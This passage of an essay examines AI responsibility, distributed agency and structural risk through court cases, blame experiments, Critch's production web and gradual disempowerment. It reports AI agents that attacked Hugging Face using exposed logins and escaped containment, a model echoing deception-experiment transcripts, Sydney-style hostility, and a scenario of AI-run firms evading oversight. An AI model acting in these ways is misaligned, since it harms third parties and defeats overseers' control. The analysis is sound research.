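Schmitz and Bryson call a structure in which responsibility drains away an "ethics sink". They argue that these sinks result from decisions about how the technology and the institution are designed, so a public body that has one cannot claim that AI made it inevitable. They ask public bodies to keep clear lines of human accountability, to ensure staff can verify that a system works correctly, and to use AI only where it does not damage the body's legitimacy or its long-term care for the public. Staff can verify a system's work without understanding how the model works internally. For example, if a model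 marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents and check.

Checking is much harder when a system estimates which families are likely to commit benefit fraud. An official has nothing to compare a family's score with, and may not learn for years how accurate the scores were. If applied strictly, the requirement to verify would rule out many uses that governments want. That might be an advantage, but it makes the proposal more demanding than it first appears.

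*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) takes the opposite position. Kropp, a sociologist, and Renner, a child psychiatrist, discuss a boy they call Noah, whose story they composed from current observations to protect patients' privacy. Noah learned to wash his hands during the pandemic, and five years later he cannot stop. His therapists, who see him for 45 minutes a week, offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals him when his stress rises. Noah then tries to resist the urge to wash.

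Kropp and Renner say that Noah, the wristband and the therapists have "co-agency", because they produce the result together and change one another. Noah's washing has become nearly automatic, and the wristband may learn to adjust its own thresholds. They distinguish accountability, which concerns what someone has done, from responsibility, which concerns what someone ought to do in the future. In their view, nobody can assign either to individual people or machines, because both arise within the network.

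They see a danger in this themselves, because therapists, technicians and parents may each assume that somebody else is taking care of the problem. They respond with seven guidelines for everyone involved, including keeping the design open to revision, checking the calibration continually, and making sure therapists can ignore the data when they need to. They also write that certain people authorise the introduction of AI, "and none of those actors is AI itself".

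That last observation is the best one in the article, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that responsibility has no separate bearers, because whoever authorised the wristband is one. The guidelines don't say who must do what, though this is not very difficult to work out. The manufacturer can test the sensors on children, the hospital can decide where the data may go, and the therapist can notice if Noah starts avoiding school because the wristband goes off there. They all depend on one another, as Kropp and Renner say, which is a reason to write down who does which job.

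Owners can still be held responsible when agency is distributed. Bengtsson (2018), in *Ethics Exists in Communication*, points out that Latour can deny that humans are the masters of technology without denying that they invent and build it. Someone can be answerable for a thing without being its master. The law has long treated animals this way. In England, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes even if he was careful, partly because the tiger can act by itself. By the same reasoning, an AI company's description of its product as highly autonomous could support holding the company liable.

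### Two verdicts

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all information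 on its website, whether from a page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

The case is small, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but it shows why calling software an agent is a poor defence. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a person. In the Workday case, the word "agent" has helped the plaintiff. Judge Lin let Mobley's claim continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make Workday itself liable under discrimination law.

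*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) was a harder case because a human driver had plainly done something wrong. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had led them to trust it too much.

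In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at 129 million dollars, making Tesla's share about 43 million. It then added 200 million dollars in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The jurors could assign these percentages even if interacting causes have no definite shares, because they were comparing how far each side had fallen short of what it should have done. People can make that comparison, roughly, without dividing up the causes. The punitive damages had even less to do with causation, since their purpose is to punish and deter. Because of them, Tesla owed nearly three quarters of the total award although it had a third of the fault. The driver, who was looking for his phone at 60 miles an hour, did not become a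 moral crumple zone, although Tesla's defence would have made him one.

Legislators can also avoid the question of fault. Under a European Union directive that applies to products sold from December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a job applicant whose only loss is that nobody read his application, so even generous liability rules can fail to address disempowerment.

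### How people divide blame

In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people whom they blamed for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second one who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars. The jury in Miami gave the driver the larger share of the blame, but its punitive award was not lenient.

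Mads Arnestad and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing Elish's idea. They told participants about mistakes by automated systems, some of which had a manual mode that let a person take over. Participants blamed the person more when the system had a manual mode, even if the person would not have had time to use it. A company that adds an override button may thus move blame onto its users without giving them real control.

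An experiment by Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) is the most relevant to the fear that talk of agency protects owners. They gave 347 people a story about an AI system that risked poisoning others by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were more willing to say that a more sophisticated system knew about the risk, and to blame it. The results also suggested that some of this blame shifted from the human user to the system. Timaite and Castelle cite other work by the same two researchers for the finding that people look for a human to hold accountable when a robot does harm. Both findings could hold if people first look for a human but become less insistent when told that the machine is sophisticated. A company would then have a reason to describe its system that way.

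When an AI system gets a case right, people can also judge a professional's mistake more harshly. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. When an AI system had missed the bleed too, 50 percent sided with the patient, compared with about 73 percent when it had found the bleed. For the cancer, the figures were about 64 and 79 percent. It is reasonable to think worse of someone who ignores a correct warning, but doctors who know about such reactions may start to follow the software's advice against their own judgment to avoid blame.

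All of these participants judged strangers in short stories and had nothing at stake. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when they can act through a machine. Participants rolled dice and earned more by reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine and only had to choose how far it should pursue profit over accuracy, between 12 and 16 percent chose full honesty. When participants had to write explicit rules for the machine, about three quarters were honest.

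This study is stronger evidence for the objection than the vignettes are, although it did not measure blame. The participants knew what they wanted, and the machine did exactly what its setting implied. The only change was that they no longer had to say the false number themselves. If managers behave the same way, some will ask a system for better results and avoid finding out how it gets them. Requiring them to write down their instructions might do more good than arguing about whether the system is an agent.

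### Shared causes and separate duties

People who help cause a harm do not necessarily share responsibility for it. The ExploitGym paper helped cause the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents read it and drew the wrong conclusion about the marker, but the researchers who published it did nothing wrong. The users who had left their logins exposed were careless, but they could hardly have expected hundreds of AI agents to search for them. OpenAI's staff were supposed to contain the agents and missed chances to stop them. The agents did the most to cause the attack, but people can demand little of them except through OpenAI, which can retrain them or switch them off.

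A person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. If two night guards both have a duty to lock the same door and both forget, each is fully to blame for forgetting, and neither can use the other as an excuse. Courts do divide compensation, because a victim should not receive it twice. People who fear that distributing agency must reduce the owner's responsibility are treating blame as if it were compensation. Owners may still benefit from this confusion, as the experiment with the fertiliser suggests.

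Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody has failed in a recognised duty. Suppose an employer buys popular screening software, the vendor builds what its customers ask for, and a recruiter works through the list she is given. The software treats every group fairly and breaks no law. If enough employers do the same, applicants lose much of their say, and there may be nobody to blame for what has happened. But somebody can still take on a duty for the future. A legislature could require every employer that rejects people by software to name a person who is answerable for rereading applications on request.

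## What the distributed view adds to the analysis of structural risk

A job applicant can lose influence even when the employer, the software vendor and the recruiter have all done their jobs properly. Such a loss doesn't fit the categories that analysts of AI risk have mostly used, which are misuse, in which somebody uses a system for a bad purpose, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, asked analysts to consider structural risk as well, which comes from how incentives and institutions are arranged.

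One of their examples is the European railway system of 1914. Because its timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though others dispute it. If it did, the railways contributed to the war while running as their designers intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking what would change if one person or company had behaved differently. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, and keeping a dangerous tool from a criminal can prevent misuse, but a structural risk would stay much the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

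AI can increase the pressures that push people toward harmful decisions. If it helped one nuclear power track another's submarines, the second might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous, as they did before a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

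Whether this crash counts as structural depends on what one wants to explain. A single engineer could probably have prevented Herzberg's death by insisting on keeping the brake enabled. But the next engineer would have had the same worries about competitors and the unit's future, so the risk of such crashes would have remained. Latour would probably have preferred this example to the word "structure", because it points to a particular brake and a particular budget decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't explain how to find such details behind a word like "competition" in other cases, but ANT researchers are good at this.

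### Competition as the cause

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes a scenario in which competition leads to human extinction and no single person or machine is the cause. Technology companies sell software that helps managers and then replaces them. Firms that don't automate fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. People get very cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

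A second and a third version end the same way. In the second, the software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies rather than lose their business, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then grow faster, so the strict ones relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. In the production web, the cause is competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop because faster production methods keep spreading and slower ones, including human workers, keep disappearing. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed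 to the concept, argued in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than particular firms do.

An assemblage depends much more on its particular members than Critch's agent-agnostic processes do. EDF's plan for a country of electric cars shrank when Renault left, whereas in an agent-agnostic process another car maker would have taken Renault's place. Real arrangements can resemble either one. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Researchers can therefore find out whether an arrangement is agent-agnostic by looking at what happened after a member left.

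Critch's three versions cannot show that his process is robust, because he chose how each one ended. His story also has a gap. If every automated company did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to leave the farmland alone, and a slightly lower profit need not ruin the company. One reply is that boards would give up their checks one at a time, since each check slows a company down while its rivals speed up. Another reply comes from the story itself, where the companies' real objectives are opaque numbers left over from training. But on that second reply, competition is only part of the cause, because the outcome also depends on the machines' objectives.

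Critch thinks an outcome can be explained both by its agents and by the pressure on them. The first explanation is a reason to build systems that strongly prefer to keep people in charge, and the second is a reason to ease the competition. He thinks both measures are probably necessary. He also declines to call the process itself an agent, because he expects the confusion to outweigh the benefit. Latour might have avoided similar confusion by not calling the gun an agent.

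### Lost participation and accumulated harm

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put less weight on competition alone and more on what people contribute. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. A coffee drinker can buy coffee because somebody pays her for useful work. If AI did that work more cheaply, she would lose her income, and producers would lose part of their reason to make what she wants.

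On this account, people are disempowered because firms, officials and individuals, each following their own incentives, replace them with machines. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They also argue that losses in one area can lead to losses in others. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can fund lobbying against laws that would protect the remaining ones.

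"Gradual Disempowerment" resembles Latour's view of power because it explains what a government can do by the people who carry out its orders. But it describes "the economy", "culture" and "the state" as large systems that drift, and an ANT researcher would want to trace the people and things that make up each one. It also focuses throughout on what happens to humans, while ANT's rule of symmetry gives humans no special place in a description.

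In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative existential risk, many smaller harms add up until some event sets off a collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her main scenario, which combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. These harms cause the collapse by weakening a society together. People who have often heard faked recordings might, for instance, ignore a genuine flood warning. This resembles an assemblage, since the connections matter more than any one harm, but an assemblage is a working arrangement and Kasirzadeh describes one that is breaking down. Her account also requires a final event, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* every office could stay open and run efficiently while people lost influence.

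Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts make people too passive. In both, he argues, feedback loops only ever make the danger worse, and hardly anyone resists. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, whose union negotiated rules on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions differ.

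This is a fair criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail. Automated surveillance could let a government stop protests early, and attempts to correct one system through another could backfire. The Luddites don't help Jedlička much, since he grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters are a better example because they won a written agreement. But the studios still needed them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when people's work is no longer needed.

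### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Governments need money, soldiers and officials, and most get all three from their own people. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to work. In countries where the government gets most of its revenue from oil, often called rentier states, rulers depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

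AI could put many more governments in this position. If machines did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, so a government would have less reason to keep its citizens skilled or content. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders. Software could draft laws and decide cases, perhaps in ways too complicated for citizens to follow. Governments would adopt these systems because the systems cost less than officials and seemed easier to control, and because rival states were adopting them. Elections could continue, but fewer government decisions would depend on them.

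Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI and shared out the money to replace lost wages, the burden of keeping the economy working for people would shift to the state. The government would support its citizens financially instead of being funded by them, which would give it new power over them.

Kulveit and colleagues cite neither Callon nor Latour. Jedlička cites Callon and comes closer to combining STS with the idea of gradual disempowerment, but he lists social mechanisms instead of tracing one chain of people and things. One can trace such a chain for the state, starting with its money.

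#### The money

In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got about half of its revenue from individual income tax, about a third from payroll taxes, and about a tenth from tax on company profits. Since 1943, employers have taken income tax out of wages, so most workers never hand it over themselves. The government has thus already delegated much of its tax collection to payroll departments. A worker's influence comes more from doing a job that somebody needs done than from agreeing to pay tax.

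If an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI agents, the treasury stops collecting tax on the staff's wages. Some of the money that paid those wages becomes profit for the insurer, and some goes to the AI company. The companies' accounts then become a passage point, because the treasury has to go through them to tax that money. Large companies can often choose the country where they report a profit.

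In Ireland, for example, ten companies paid just over half of all corporation tax in 2023. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect up to 13 billion euros in unpaid tax from Apple, the government went to court to avoid receiving the money, and lost in 2024. A state that needs fewer taxpayers may therefore need the remaining ones much more. The comparison with rentier states is imperfect, because companies can move abroad and an oil field cannot. Ireland is also still a healthy democracy, so relying heavily on a few companies for one tax does not by itself deprive voters of influence.

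#### The orders

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police were waiting, but the local commanders let the marchers pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines in the commanders' place would not hold back.

An automated police force would still need people, such as engineers to update its software and staff to run its data centres. They could refuse, as Google's employees did. But they would be far fewer than the police officers are now, and they might live in another country. An officer in Leipzig could have had a sister in the crowd, which is much less likely for an engineer at a foreign supplier.

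#### The payments

If most people lived on public payments, the office that issues the payments would be a passage point for nearly everyone. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows some of the danger, although its software used simple arithmetic, not AI. From 2016 the welfare agency spread people's yearly income evenly over two-week periods and demanded repayment from anyone whose benefits then looked too high. The averages were often wrong for people with irregular work, who had to find old payslips to prove it. More than 400,000 people received unlawful demands.

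Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, challenged her debt with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that the debt had no valid basis. One person could help break the chain because she had a lawyer, a court and a law that limited what the agency could do. Such a law would be harder to use if legislation became as complicated as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

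People who live partly on public payments can also still vote, but their votes may not be enough to protect those payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on the legislature's yearly budget. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full amount, but legislators have kept paying less than the old formula would give.

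#### What would make it hard to reverse

Several ordinary decisions would make this change less reversible, in Callon's sense. A government may borrow against the revenue it expects from AI. Pension funds may buy shares in AI companies. Experienced caseworkers retire, and nobody trains new ones. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including service firms and their workers, whose livelihoods depend on AI's continued growth. Many of these people would have decent reasons to oppose any reversal, such as protecting a pension or paying a child's school fees.

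Legislators could stop the change most easily while taxes on wages still fund most of the budget. They could then tax AI companies, keep human caseworkers and guarantee payments by law without putting much of that budget at risk. Later, they would have to act against the companies whose taxes pay for the hospitals. Judges, police officers, suppliers' engineers and claimants could each interrupt part of the change, but probably not all of it.

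### What the tracing adds

Most of this chain lies in the future, where there are no observable traces to follow, and its documented links come from different countries. It still adds several things to the structural account:

- A state depends on its citizens in separate ways, which need not fail together. It could get nearly all its money from AI companies and still need human police who might refuse to shoot.
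- *Gradual Disempowerment* stresses how independent of its citizens a state could become. Following the money shows a new dependence on the companies that pay the tax, which makes the owner answer more plausible for this pathway.
- Some warning signs would show up well before elections lost their meaning. Examples are the share of revenue from the ten largest taxpayers, the number of people who have to agree before the police use force, and the share of benefit appeals that a human hears.
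- It matters who pays a tax on AI as well as how much they pay. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue. If two suppliers paid nearly all of it, they could bargain with the government in a way that thousands of smaller firms using AI could not.

The last point meets the standard for the weak form of the distributed answer because it changes what one would recommend. The result is still modest, since an economist worried about a narrow tax base could have reached it without Callon's work.

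A more abstract description can hide such choices. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a similar scenario into a flowchart, in which more capable AI leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford to live. It classes the risk as unintentional, with many agents involved, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, for example by making sure that people's needs are met. That is sensible, but the flowchart leaves out the people who sign contracts and draft tax laws, so it gives little idea of who could have acted earlier.

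### Forecasts that change what they describe

Tracing a chain can also bring in the forecasts people make about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) is about a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published the theory in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago. At first, prices there often differed from the formula's. Black then sold traders sheets of calculated prices, which they used to spot mispriced options. Their trading moved market prices closer to the formula's. After the 1987 crash, prices moved away from the formula again, and the gap lasted.

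Callon had argued that economics is performative, meaning that it helps to make the economy it describes. MacKenzie distinguished several claims this word can cover. People may use a theory without any effect, or their use of it may change what happens. That change may make things fit the theory better, as the price sheets did, or worse, which MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. Merton's father, the sociologist Robert K. Merton, had described a simpler case in 1948, in which customers hear that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

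Benchmarks for AI can work like the price sheets. In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. Researchers trained and compared their systems on these categories, so for several years vision systems were judged partly on how well they could tell dog breeds apart. The test was meant to measure progress, but it also influenced what researchers worked on.

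Forecasts can affect people without coming true. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Surveys later found that the prospect of AI put some medical students off radiology, but hospitals still need radiologists a decade later. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a stronger version of this effect, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. If firms and students expect machines to take over a skill, they stop paying for training in it, which leaves fewer people who could do the work instead. Jedlička says that the paper leaves out how people interpret AI, but anticipatory disinvestment depends on those interpretations.

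A description can also change an AI system directly, by entering its training data. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive or hostile. Users posted the conversations, and newspapers wrote about them. Kulveit and colleagues report that later models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This shows that the character had spread, though these models can presumably play many other well-known characters on request too. The companies also responded to the story and now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

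In 2025, Anthropic reported a case that bears more directly on risk warnings. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated fictional details from published experiments on whether models would deceive their trainers, because transcripts of those experiments had got into its training data. Material from research meant to warn people about deceptive models had, in a small way, made a model sound like one. Anthropic corrected the problem before release.

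Critics of catastrophe warnings are usually concerned with their political effect. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They call narratives about existential risk highly performative. As evidence, they cite a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction, and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind such warnings, helped to draft.

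These examples show that warnings reached politicians, but not that they helped cause what they warned of. The governor vetoed the Californian bill, so the warnings had limited influence even on the law. Bareis and colleagues also count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved this agenda into US policymaking, although he published an essay in 2023 dismissing the fear that AI would kill people. Their complaint about neglected topics is stronger, but they searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, and left out unreviewed work such as Critch's post.

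A warning may also prevent the predicted outcome if people act on it. Jedlička expects that the idea of an approaching "technological singularity", a point at which AI transforms everything, could provoke enough resistance to change AI's course before that point. He calls this a social singularity. Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2026, when OpenAI tightened its controls because of what Astra might be able to do. If nothing terrible then happens, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or helped prevent the harm. Forecasters who want credit for prevention have to say beforehand what they expect to happen if nobody acts.

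### What structural analysis has to supply

ANT provides no way to estimate how likely any of this is. A researcher could describe every link between a payroll office and a treasury and still have no idea whether the change will come in ten years or never. Structural accounts at least prompt people to give numbers. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of about a 50 percent chance that, after somebody develops AI, humanity gradually gives up control to it in a way that ends in extinction. This is one person's judgment, and nobody could calculate it from the production-web story, but other people can dispute the number and ask what evidence would change it.

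ANT researchers also rarely compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This matters for the argument about taxes, much of which depends on the example of the rentier state. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil was associated with less democracy. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found little sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If Haber and Menaldo are right, losing the need for citizens' taxes may matter less than Kulveit and colleagues fear, but tracing within one country could not settle the question.

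ANT offers no measure of lost power either. Kulveit and colleagues propose several, including the share of national income that goes to AI systems, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These would be useful, but they mostly measure how much people use AI or how hard the law is to read, and tax codes were already complex before chatbots existed.

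A better measure would show how often people get what they want when others want something else. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with the wishes of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually agree, so average Americans often get what they want anyway. Whoever is right, researchers need such a measure from before AI spread, because without it they could blame AI for a lack of influence that already existed.

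Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about each link in a traced chain: if this supplier refused, would another do the same work next month? They could also ask what would change if the owner or the system were replaced, and who can withdraw. Experiments could help too. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) draws on Latour and Callon to study how AI filters what people see before they think about it, and proposes removing the AI once people are used to it to find out how much they depend on it. A government could do this in its own offices. If a benefits agency switched off its software for a week each year, it would learn whether its staff could still pay people and how that changed over time.
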